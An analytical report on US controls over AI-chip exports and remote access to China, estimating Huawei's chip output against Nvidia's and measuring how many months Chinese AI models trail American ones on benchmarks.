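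The exemption for recommender systems depends on what a customer does with its chips, which a supplier cannot easily see. ByteDance, one of the largest renters, also runs TikTok's recommender system, one of the largest in the world. The same chips can recommend videos at one time and train a language model at another. Operators must submit information to BIS to use the exemption, but Legal 500 lists the exemption's details among the questions BIS has left open.

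A consultant at Hutong Research told Hindustan Times that middlemen may lease computing capacity for Chinese companies in places such as Japan or Kazakhstan. The duty to check customers applies there too, but a supplier would have to trace ownership through several companies, some of which may exist only on paper.

BIS also has less power over chips that have already been exported. An operator that refuses to apply for a licence by February risks losing future shipments, but that is a serious threat only if it wants more chips. BIS could try to fine the operator, but WilmerHale doubts that the agency has clear authority over the sale of computing power. BIS itself had argued for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law.

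The rule's effect therefore depends heavily on enforcement. ChinaTalk calls the rule a landmark but doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce it now that Huang has returned to Nvidia. Even under strict enforcement, Beijing could let in the roughly 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong, which equal about half of ChinaTalk's estimate of rented capacity. The rule also gives companies that could previously rent Blackwell chips legally more reason to buy them on the black market.

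### Checking where chips are

Location checks would help against smuggling. CNAS recommended software that lets a chip's owner prove that it is not in China, and proposed that BIS make such proof a condition of export licences. One method measures how long a message takes to travel. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge, and the chip returns an answer that only it can sign. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives the answer within 2 milliseconds of sending the challenge, the chip is at most 200 kilometres away, so it could be in Johor. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, could not answer in less than 26 milliseconds.

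Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it had deployed technology to track its chips' locations, according to Hindustan Times. In the Megaspeed case, Nvidia had to count servers site by site to learn that 50,000 chips were unaccounted for. Regular location checks could have revealed within days that chips were missing and which exporter had sold them.

Location checks don't work on a chip that is never connected to the internet, and a chip's owner may block the software. A missing response would still help investigators, because they could ask the registered owner to show them the chip. Beijing is also likely to object to the checks, since its internet regulator summoned Nvidia in 2025 over alleged functions of this kind. The checks can expose smuggling, but a chip that is in Johor, as its papers state, passes no matter who rents it, so the duty to check customers is still needed.

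Host governments can also use electricity records to check whether chips are where companies say they are. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their imports of AI chips and their electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Large-scale electricity use is hard to fake. A Blackwell chip draws roughly a kilowatt, so 50,000 of them running at full load need about 50 megawatts before cooling. If a company reports that many chips but uses only a fraction of that power, the chips are either idle or somewhere else.

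## How far Chinese-made chips fill the gap

If the United States stopped all smuggling and renting, Chinese AI companies would depend on licensed imports, the chips they already have, and whatever Chinese factories can make. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips, will produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, with the computing power of 880,000 H100s. It estimates that Nvidia will produce 5.9 million chips, with the computing power of 23 million H100s. Huawei's output would therefore have a little under 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's, or up to 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's range.

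Huawei designs its Ascend processors but needs other companies to make the parts. Its logic dies come mainly from SMIC, and it will have to get a growing share of its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from CXMT, China's largest memory maker.

### SMIC's process and its yields

Without EUV machines, SMIC has to print its finest patterns in several passes. Its newest process, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips fits 224 million. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that took apart an N+3 chip, found it as dense as TSMC's N6, an improved 7-nanometre process, but more complex, less efficient and with poorer process control. Epoch AI expects SMIC to remain at the equivalent of 5 nanometres at best through 2030, leaving TSMC's chips about twice as dense.

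Each extra pass increases the chance of spoiling the wafer. TrendForce estimates yields of about 20% on N+3 and its planned successor, N+4, and says that many Chinese designers have chosen the older N+2 process because it is more reliable. Tom's Hardware cites a Bloomberg figure of about 20% for the largest dies of Cambricon, another Chinese designer. These are outsiders' estimates, and yields usually improve as a factory gains experience.

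Huawei has adapted its designs to low yields by using smaller dies. Its best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, had two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while the Ascend 950 has two of about 400. If 20% of the smaller dies work, the formula used earlier for Rapidus implies about 0.4 fatal defects per square centimetre, and only 7% of the larger dies would work. Each wafer would then give Huawei about three times as much working silicon with the smaller dies. The formula ignores dies that a designer can rescue by switching off the damaged parts. Huawei could use large dies in 2025 partly because TSMC had made many of them. In 2024 Huawei obtained about $500 million of TSMC's 7-nanometre wafers through another company, Sophgo, in breach of the American rules.

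Analysts disagree about whether SMIC has enough capacity. SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and that Huawei's AI chips would need at most 20,000 a month. In *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, a commentary in the Taiwanese trade publication DigiTimes, Liang and Li (2026) call that capacity a more immediate limit than China's ability to design chips. Both could be right if Huawei gets priority at SMIC and smaller designers have to wait.

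### The shortage of memory

Epoch AI thinks that memory limits Huawei more than logic does. Before the American restrictions on HBM took effect, Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign memory. That was enough for one to two million Ascend chips, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

CXMT has started to make HBM3, which South Korean companies began shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis' forecast that CXMT's HBM production will grow from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028.

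In the meantime Huawei has split the Ascend 950 into two versions. The 950PR probably uses memory related to the cheaper kind found in phones, which CXMT already makes in volume. The chip's memory bandwidth is low, so Huawei sells it for *prefill*, the stage in which a model reads the user's request. The chip processes all the words together at this stage, so arithmetic is the bottleneck. Huawei makes the 950DT, which has HBM, for writing the answer, a stage that depends on memory bandwidth. Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 production shows how much the company still relies on foreign memory.

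| Chip | Units | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Probably Chinese, not HBM |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Foreign HBM, smuggled |

About a third of the chips contain foreign memory. Epoch AI calls its smuggling figures highly speculative because it inferred them from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors.

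### From wafers to H100-equivalents

A rough calculation shows why memory is the tighter limit. For logic:

1. A standard wafer, 300 millimetres across, has room for about 140 dies of 400 square millimetres.
2. At a yield of 20%, 28 of them work, enough for 14 Ascend 950 processors.
3. At 20,000 wafers a month, SMIC could supply 3.4 million processors a year.
4. Each processor has about half the computing power of an H100, so the total is about 1.7 million H100-equivalents.

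For Chinese-made HBM:

1. Suppose a memory wafer holds 500 dies of 3 gigabytes each. If a fifth are usable, it provides 300 gigabytes.
2. Epoch AI allows five months between starting a wafer and finishing a chip, so only wafers that CXMT started by about July count toward 2026. On the forecast above, that is roughly 100,000 wafers, or 30 million gigabytes.
3. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75% of this, or 22.5 million gigabytes.
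4. A 950DT with 96 gigabytes of memory is the smaller of the two 950DT models, and Huawei could make about 234,000 of them. They equal about 120,000 H100s.

SMIC could therefore supply logic for about 14 times as many processors as CXMT could supply with HBM. Doubling CXMT's yield would immediately let Huawei make twice as many 950DTs, but doubling SMIC's yield would not increase output until Huawei found more memory. The estimated total is sensitive to the assumed number of memory dies per wafer, but Epoch AI's fuller model gives nearly the same figure, 240,000.

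### The Ascend 950 and Nvidia's chips

The table compares the chips by peak speed in petaflops (thousands of trillions of operations a second).

| Chip | 8-bit speed | 4-bit speed | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100, 2022 | 2 | Not supported | 3.35 TB/s |
| Ascend 950PR, 2026 | 1 | 2 | 1.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 950DT, 2026 | 1 | 2 | 4 TB/s |
| Nvidia B300 (Blackwell) | Not compared | 13.5 | 8 TB/s |
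| Nvidia Rubin, 2026 | Not compared | 35 | 22 TB/s |

Huawei's 950DT has slightly more memory bandwidth than the H100 but does half as much arithmetic per second. Tom's Hardware places the 950PR, another Huawei chip, between the H100 and the H200. That is plausible only if the comparison uses the 950PR's 4-bit speed, because those Nvidia chips have no 4-bit mode.

The Ascend 950 is also weaker than the 910C by Epoch AI's conversion, which rates the 910C at about 0.8 of an H100. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, suggests that Huawei's apparent step backward may mean that SMIC and other Chinese factories are struggling to make powerful chips in quantity. Huawei says its next two generations, the Ascend 960 due in late 2027 and the 970 due in late 2028, will each double performance. SMIC's denser process will contribute only about 20%, so most of the gain has to come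 from larger dies or more dies in each package. The 960 would be the first Ascend to beat Nvidia's H200, but TrendForce says it may not be widely available until 2028.

Price narrows Nvidia's advantage. If a 950DT costs $20,000 and a B300 $40,000, as Epoch AI assumes, Nvidia's chip does about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, but the two provide the same memory bandwidth per dollar. A Chinese company that mostly runs models for its customers therefore gives up less by buying Ascend chips than it would seem from their speeds alone.

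### Why the estimates of China's output differ

The Institute for Progress gives a lower figure than Epoch AI. It put China's production at 1% to 4% of American production in 2025 and forecast 1% to 2% for 2026. It made the forecast while Washington was still considering whether to allow H200 sales to China, and before Huawei began mass production of the 950PR.

The two organisations' comparisons also differ in scope, since Epoch AI compares Huawei with Nvidia alone, while the Institute compares China with the United States. If Nvidia's share of American output is the same as its share of the installed stock, Google and Amazon add about 40% to Nvidia's 23 million H100-equivalents, bringing the American total to roughly 33 million. Huawei's output equals 2.7% of that total. Including other Chinese designers, which Epoch AI assumes make up about a fifth of Chinese output, raises the figure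 to 3.3%, still above the Institute's range.

Foreign memory may explain the rest of the difference. Huawei's output falls from 880,000 to about 500,000 H100-equivalents if chips containing foreign memory are excluded. Adding a fifth for other designers brings the Chinese total to about 625,000, or 1.9% of the American one. The Institute's figure would agree with Epoch AI's if it counted only what China can make from its own parts, though the Institute may have reached it another way.

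In all the forecasts, China's share stays small even as its output grows. The Council on Foreign Relations assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027, an assumption it considered very aggressive. Huawei's computing power would still fall from 5% of Nvidia's to 4% and then 2%, because Nvidia's output would grow faster.

Epoch AI projects that with Chinese-made HBM alone, Huawei would produce about one million H100-equivalents in 2028, around 1% of Nvidia's output. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese suppliers can give Huawei, and its chips do 2.7 times as much arithmetic per gigabyte, so its output is about 200 times Huawei's. By 2028 less of the gap would come from memory supply and more from chip performance. The memory ratio would fall to 11 but the arithmetic ratio would rise to 9, leaving a gap of about 100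 times. Measured by memory bandwidth, Huawei's 2028 output would be 3.2% of Nvidia's.

### Large clusters, electricity and software

Huawei makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910C chips, while Nvidia's standard Blackwell rack links 72. Tom's Hardware reports that the Huawei system delivers about 300 petaflops and draws nearly four times as much power as Nvidia's. Nvidia's rack provides about 180 petaflops, at 2.5 per chip, so Huawei's system has about two-thirds more computing power but uses more than twice as much electricity per operation.

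The CloudMatrix's extra electricity costs little compared with its chips. If the CloudMatrix draws 560 kilowatts and an Nvidia rack draws 140, then at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour the CloudMatrix uses about $390,000 of electricity a year, while enough Nvidia racks to match its computing power use about $165,000. The difference of $225,000 is about 3% of the price of 384 chips at $20,000 each. A country with plenty of generating capacity can absorb the extra demand, but a data centre with a fixed grid connection gets less than half as much computing from the CloudMatrix as from Nvidia racks.

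Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950, links up to 8,192 chips. Convequity's *Huawei Ascend AI Chip Roadmap & System level performance data* reproduces Huawei's claim that the system has 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's Rubin rack. It also has 114 times as many chips, so by that figure one Ascend 950 provides about a seventeenth of the computing power of one Rubin chip. In Nvidia's rack, all 72 chips can exchange data at full speed at the same time. Huawei cannot build such a network for thousands of chips, so data travels between distant chips through shared links that can become congested. Epoch AI notes that Huawei has not published measurements showing how much this slows a real job.

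Larger clusters let more chips work on one model, but they don't increase the number of chips available. A company that uses 8,000 Ascends to match 500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips takes all 8,000 from a supply that SMIC's and CXMT's output already limits.

Software further reduces the useful computing power of Huawei's chips. Nearly all AI engineers have learned to program Nvidia's chips with its CUDA software. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is newer, and engineers find it harder to use. Poor software can leave most of a chip's computing power unused. Epoch AI cites SemiAnalysis tests in which the same Nvidia system generated 1,920 tokens a second per chip with one program for running models and 9,228 with another. If Huawei's software reached 30% of a chip's peak speed and Nvidia's reached 50%, Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents would do the work of about 530,000.

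DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory best known for building strong models with limited hardware, is helping to improve the software for Huawei's Ascend chips. On 30 September 2026 it released free programming tools that it had developed with Huawei for the Ascend 950. They include a library for matrix multiplication and another for moving data between chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek and Huawei release open-source Ascend AI programming tools*. DeepSeek says that matrix multiplication on a 950DT reached 99.8% of the chip's theoretical speed under certain conditions, Mynavi News' *DeepSeek、Huawei Ascend向けAI基盤をオープンソース化。NVIDIA CUDA依存低減へ* (2026) reports. That result covers one kind of calculation, and in a training run chips also spend much of their time waiting for data from memory and from other chips.

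### Running models and training them

Weaker chips can run a finished model more easily than they can train a new one. To run a model, a company can divide its users among many small groups of chips, and if one group fails, the others keep working. In training, thousands of chips work on one calculation, which can go only as fast as the slowest chip. Suppose each chip fails once in five years on average. In a cluster of 20,000, a chip fails about every two hours, and engineers have to restart from the last saved copy of the model. If the chips are half as fast, finishing the same job in the same time takes 40,000 of them, and one fails about every hour.

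There is much better evidence that Ascend chips can run AI models than that they can train them. Chinese companies already use them to run DeepSeek's models, and Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* quotes a Chinese researcher who says that Huawei's and Cambricon's chips can handle many such tasks.

DeepSeek's first known attempt to train a major model on Ascend failed. Huawei sent engineers to help with the model, called R2, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips. When DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026, Huawei said its chips had done part of the training of V4-Flash, the lighter version, but did not say how much. Will DePue concluded that DeepSeek trained recent models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Both claims can be true, because a laboratory can train different models, or different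 stages of one model, on different chips.

In June 2026 the Shenzhen government announced that a Huawei-led team had post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model on 1,000 Ascend 910C chips, according to James's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (2026). *Post-training* refines a model after *pre-training*, which gives the model its general abilities and takes far more computing power. Feng's *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (2026) calls the work a leap but adds that Chinese chips still struggle with training. A thousand 910Cs have the computing power of about 800 H100s, far too few to pre-train a leading model. The announcement is evidence that the chips' software can handle a very large model, but not that it can keep tens of thousands of chips working for months.

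DeepSeek's next model, V5, could supply that evidence. On 3 November 2026 the Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily, citing industry sources, reported that DeepSeek planned to train V5 on Huawei's Ascend chips (TechNode, 2026). Li (2026) adds that the training would reportedly take place in 2027, mainly on the Ascend 950.

Huawei could probably supply enough chips for one such run. If V5 needed 10^26 operations and DeepSeek wanted to finish in four months at half of peak speed, it would need about 40,000 950DTs, an eighth of Epoch AI's estimate for 2026. At a quarter of peak speed, it would need 80,000. Supplying every laboratory at once would be harder. Alibaba has said it will train more of its Qwen models on chips from its subsidiary T-Head, according to Hindustan Times, but T-Head needs wafers and memory from the same few Chinese suppliers. Analysts quoted in Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas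 Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* expect Huawei's systems to fill only part of the gap by 2027.

### Do the controls speed up China's self-reliance?

Many critics argue that export restrictions are self-defeating because they give Chinese companies a protected market and a reason to buy from one another. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that the restrictions had given China's chip companies energy and government support, according to JawaPos' *Pembatasan Cip AS Tak Bendung Kemajuan AI Tiongkok* (2026). Nvidia had a commercial interest in this argument, but the figures partly support it.

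- **Market share.** Nvidia held about 90% of China's market for AI chips before the controls, according to Epoch AI. In 2026 Huang put its share at zero, and TrendForce projected that Chinese suppliers would take about half of the market for high-end chips.
- **Redirected budgets.** Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026. Cambricon's revenue grew fourteen-fold in a year, and ByteDance places more than half of its orders.
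- **Future supply.** If CXMT meets the forecast for 2028, it will have increased its HBM production twentyfold in three years.

The newsletter essay *Two Can Play at That Game* (Jordamøn, 2026) adds that Washington's reversals did as much damage as the restrictions. After the US government banned chips, approved them and banned them again, Chinese planners concluded that they could not rely on an American supplier. Shanghai and other cities began to require state-owned data centres to buy more than half of their chips from Chinese companies.

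Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Nvidia's share fell partly because Beijing discouraged purchases, and it rose above zero again when some licensed H200s reached China. Global Times' *US chip curb debate cannot stymie China's AI progress* cites a 123.4% rise in SMIC's third-quarter profit, but SMIC mostly makes older chips. Even 60,000 wafers a month of advanced capacity would be only about 12% of its total by wafer area. Demand for AI chips has also grown everywhere, so Chinese chipmakers would have sold more anyway.

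China was pursuing self-reliance in chips long before the October 2022 controls, and set up its first national chip fund in 2014. Antena 3's *Cum și-a construit China propria industrie de cipuri*, which relays the New York Times, puts state investment in the programme at more than $150 billion and reports that the controls slowed China's chip development but strengthened Beijing's ambition. Oxford Economics' *US chip exports unlikely to derail China's local production push* (2026) says that China accelerated a longstanding effort after American restrictions began in 2019, and expects the effort to continue even if Nvidia sells the H200 there. This evidence suggests that the controls sped up the spending, but that removing them now would not stop it.

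Controls on equipment limit what that money can buy. RAND, an American research organisation, judged in *Full Stack* (2025) that massive state support would struggle to overcome them. Even the Chinese state newspaper Global Times quotes an industry expert who calls the most advanced lithography machines a remaining bottleneck. The self-reliance argument is therefore strongest against a policy that withholds chips but sells the machines to make them, as roughly happened with older immersion machines until 2024.

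Whether China has lost more compute than it gained from the controls depends on what would have happened without them, but a rough comparison is possible. Suppose the controls doubled Huawei's 2028 output from Chinese-made HBM, from 500,000 to one million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce nearly 100 million that year. If China could have bought just 5% of those, it would have lost about 5 million and gained 500,000. The comparison could look different after 2030. In Epoch AI's optimistic case, Huawei produces 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, and by then American companies might have permanently lost a large market because of the controls. Wessner (2026) concludes in the CSIS report *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that controls can delay China but cannot secure a lasting American lead.

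Huawei is also trying to get around the limit on lithography with *LogicFolding*, a technique that bonds one layer of logic on top of another to fit more transistors in the same area without printing finer lines. Epoch AI found that the United States and its allies do not restrict most of the bonding machines this requires. China's share of sales at Besi, the Dutch company that leads the market for one type of bonder, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the last quarter. Huawei has begun with small phone chips, which are easier to cool and have higher yields, and does not plan an Ascend processor with stacked logic until 2030. Nvidia is expected to stack its own, denser logic in 2028.

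## How far Chinese AI models trail American ones

The abilities of Chinese AI models are a more direct test of the chip controls than a count of chips. Analysts usually measure the gap as a *model lag*, the time between an American model reaching a level of ability and a Chinese model matching it, but they disagree on its length. In June 2026 David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months, while Stanford's AI Index suggested that Chinese models had largely erased it, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Much of the disagreement comes from which tests people use and which dates they count between.

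### Working out a lag

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines results from many *benchmarks*, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, into one score for each model. The scale puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an American model from June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. With scores and release dates, anyone can work out a lag:

1. On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 144.0, the highest score of any model on the market.
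2. On 28 May DeepSeek released an update of its R1 model, which scored 141.8, still too low.
3. On 25 July Alibaba released Qwen3-235B Thinking, which scored 145.3.

The lag at that level of ability was therefore four months. Epoch AI makes this kind of comparison for every day since 2023 and counts scores within one point as equal. Up to the end of 2025, the lag it measured averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14 months.

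OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 with a score of 146.8. No Chinese model had matched it by mid-December, so the lag at that level had reached eight months and was still growing. An estimate based only on July's release would have been half as long.

The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's range for the Qwen model is 141.9 to 148.4, or about three points either way. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, so a three-point error changes the estimated lag by about two and a half months. Error alone could therefore explain a difference of a month or two between estimates.

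### DeepSeek's V3 and R1

The best-known claim that China had caught up came before most of these measurements. DeepSeek, which grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, released its V3 model in late December 2024. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a *reasoning model*, which works through a problem step by step before answering. DeepSeek made R1 free to download and reported that it performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, released the month before. On 27 January Nvidia's share price fell 17%, cutting its market value by about $590 billion.

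Investors were reacting partly to a cost of $5.6 million. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 derived it from the use of 2,048 H800s, Nvidia's first chip for China with slowed links:

2.788 million chip-hours × $2 an hour = $5.576 million

The $2 was an assumed rental price. The report stated that the sum covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments. The sum also excluded salaries and the purchase of the chips, which would have cost about $60 million at $30,000 each. Turning V3 into R1 took extra training, which DeepSeek later priced at $294,000, again for computing alone. SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation and had spent some $1.6 billion on servers.

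The $5.6 million was thus a plausible price for one training run, but many people compared it with the entire budgets of American laboratories. V3 was still efficient. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 3.4 × 10^24 operations, a sixth of what OpenAI had used two years earlier for GPT-4, a much weaker model. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American laboratory Anthropic, argued that this was roughly the expected saving, because the cost of reaching a given level of ability had been falling quickly across the industry. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, and Amodei supported the chip controls.

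Critics saw R1 as proof that the controls had failed, because a small laboratory had come close to OpenAI with chips that Washington had tried to make unsuitable for the task. Scarcity also seemed to have made the laboratory's engineers more inventive. For example, to cope with the H800's slow links, they set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to manage traffic between chips.

Supporters of the controls replied that the H800 matched the H100's arithmetic speed and was legal to sell to China until late 2023, so V3 showed what Chinese engineers could do with a loophole. They argued that the effort those engineers spent on the chip's slow links showed how much even a weak restriction burdened them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In February 2025, as its user numbers surged, DeepSeek ran short of servers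 and temporarily stopped selling new credit to developers.

Supporters have the stronger argument about the chips, since almost all those DeepSeek is known to have used for V3 were legal when Nvidia sold them. For the same reason, the episode is weak evidence of how the stricter rules work. R1's standing against American models was less dramatic than the market's reaction suggested. On Epoch AI's index it scored 139.3, about three points above o1-mini, which OpenAI had released four months earlier, and three points below o1. R1's May update came within a point of o1, a little over five months after o1's release.

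### The American and British government tests

Laboratories choose which results to publish, so independent tests are a useful check on their claims. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, first compared DeepSeek's models with American ones in September 2025. It found the American models ahead on nearly all of 19 benchmarks, most clearly in software engineering and cybersecurity, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*.

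CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek's next flagship, V4 Pro, in April 2026. It borrowed a method from school examinations, in which a pupil's chance of answering a question depends on the pupil's ability and the question's difficulty:

Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

CAISI used a computer to find the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results together, which let it place models from different years on one scale. The calculation covered 35 models and 16 benchmarks and gave five fields equal weight. On the published scale, a 400-point lead multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are 14 times higher. If V4 Pro solved a certain task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time. V4 Pro scored about the same as GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

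The single score hides large differences between tests.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| School competition maths (OTIS-AIME) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Fixing faults in public software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench, not public) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
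| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, mostly unseen) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive) | 71% | 46% | 32% |

On benchmarks DeepSeek selected itself, V4 Pro was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then only two months old. But DeepSeek's technical paper, as quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations, said V4 was "approximately 3 to 6 months" behind the best models.

The Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) puts the model level with GPT-5.2 overall, a lag of six months, and with Opus 4.6 in cybersecurity, a lag of four months. Z.ai had ranked the model between the newer Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, but it scored 42% on PortBench, well below Opus 4.6.

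CAISI belongs to the department that writes the chip controls, so readers might be wary of its figures. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which has less of a stake, agrees with it on cybersecurity. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) also finds that GLM-5.2 performs as well as Claude Opus 4.6, based on 70 short tasks with five attempts at each. V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was released five months earlier.

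AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older, and V4 Pro did worse. AISI puts the overall lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025. It gives the network attacks less weight because there were few of them and they included no defenders.

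That narrowing came before American models made a large jump in April 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, released in July by the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI, beat GLM-5.2 but reached step 17 of the network attack on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models. K3 never gained full control of the target program in 41 exploit tasks, while the best American models did so in about 20.

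### An index that changes its scale

Many news reports rely on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. Its figures for 2026 appear to swing wildly. (The April and June figures for China cover only models that anyone can download.)

| 2026 | Leading American model | Leading Chinese model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | GPT-5.5, 60 | Kimi K2.6, 54 | 6 |
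| June, revised index | Claude Fable 5, 60 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, 44 | 16 |
| July | Claude Fable 5, 60 | Kimi K3, 57 | 3 |
| Late November, revised again | Claude Fable 5.2, 65 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 47 | 18 |

Part of the change comes from a revision to the index. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) scores GPT-5.5 at 60 and V4 Pro at 52. By June, after the revision, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored them at 55 and 44. The gap grew from 8 points to 11, though neither model had changed.

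Comparisons with November are even less reliable, because Kimi K3.1 Pro scores ten points below its predecessor's July result. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* says that Chinese models lost some ground on newly added tests, including one that measures how often a model invents facts. A new generation of American models also arrived between July and November. The 18-point gap fairly describes the ranking in November, but the increase from July's 3 points can't be treated as a trend.

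### The lag since 2023

The table shows how long Chinese models took to match particular American ones. It uses release dates because they are easier to compare over time than scores on a changing scale.

| Chinese model | American model it matched | Lag | Whose scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| First to pass GPT-4, May 2024 | GPT-4, March 2023 | 14 months | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek R1 update, May 2025 | o1, December 2024 | 5 months | Epoch AI |
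| Qwen3-235B Thinking, July 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 8 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months | CAISI |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 3 months | Artificial Analysis |

The lag shrank a great deal between early 2024 and mid-2025. Since then it has moved between about three and eight months without a clear direction, and some of that movement comes from differences in how the lag was measured. The table also understates China's lag, because it records each figure on the day a new Chinese model caught up with an earlier American one.

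Bloomberg Intelligence reported on 5 October 2026 that Chinese models trailed American ones by 3% on the LiveBench benchmark, down from 15% earlier in the year, according to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*. The 3% figure compares DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, which scored 81.1, with Anthropic's best score of 83.4. A small percentage gap near the top of a scale can hide a real difference, and DeepSeek's model lost 14% more points than Anthropic's. Only three of the top 15 models were Chinese.

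Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, according to Tom's Hardware. The same article also projects that the lag could reach nine months under tighter controls on chips and on copying from American models. The best supported estimate for late 2026 is about six months. The gap may have widened somewhat since the summer, but one more strong Chinese release could reverse that.

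Measuring the lag in months can also hide a widening gap in ability. In June 2024, a month after a Chinese model passed GPT-4, the best American model scored only about 4 points higher than GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index. Since January 2026, the best downloadable models, nearly all of them Chinese, have been 8 points behind on average, though they lagged by only four months. American models now improve faster, so each month of lag represents a larger difference in ability than it did in 2024.

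### Tuning to the tests

Training a model on material that resembles a public benchmark raises its score on that benchmark more than its general ability. V4 Pro's results fit this pattern, since it was close to Opus 4.6 on well-known public tests and far behind on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. But the gap may also be wider on those two tests because they are harder. Every leading model scores above 90% on the competition maths, so that test can no longer distinguish between them.

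American laboratories also tune their models to benchmarks. *GLM-5.3*, from the AI research newsletter Interconnects, calls this standard industry practice and says many companies buy training data for the benchmarks on which they are behind. If all laboratories tune equally, scores rise but the measured lag stays roughly accurate. CAISI's results suggest that the choice of tests in DeepSeek's published comparison favored DeepSeek more than a neutral choice would have, but they cannot establish how much of that advantage came from tuning.

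Independent testers, by contrast, can underestimate a model's ability. AISI says it probably underestimated the downloadable models slightly, because it did not adapt its setup to each of them. When CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on maths without the prompt that Z.ai recommends, scores were 5 to 10% lower.

### Training dates and release dates

Every lag in the table starts from the day a model went on sale, which can be months after its developer first had it. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but released it in April 2025. Counted from the announcement, China's lag at o3's level was twelve months by the end of 2025 instead of eight. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis listed Claude Fable 5 as the leading model but "currently unavailable", while the Trump administration was debating how Anthropic should release it.

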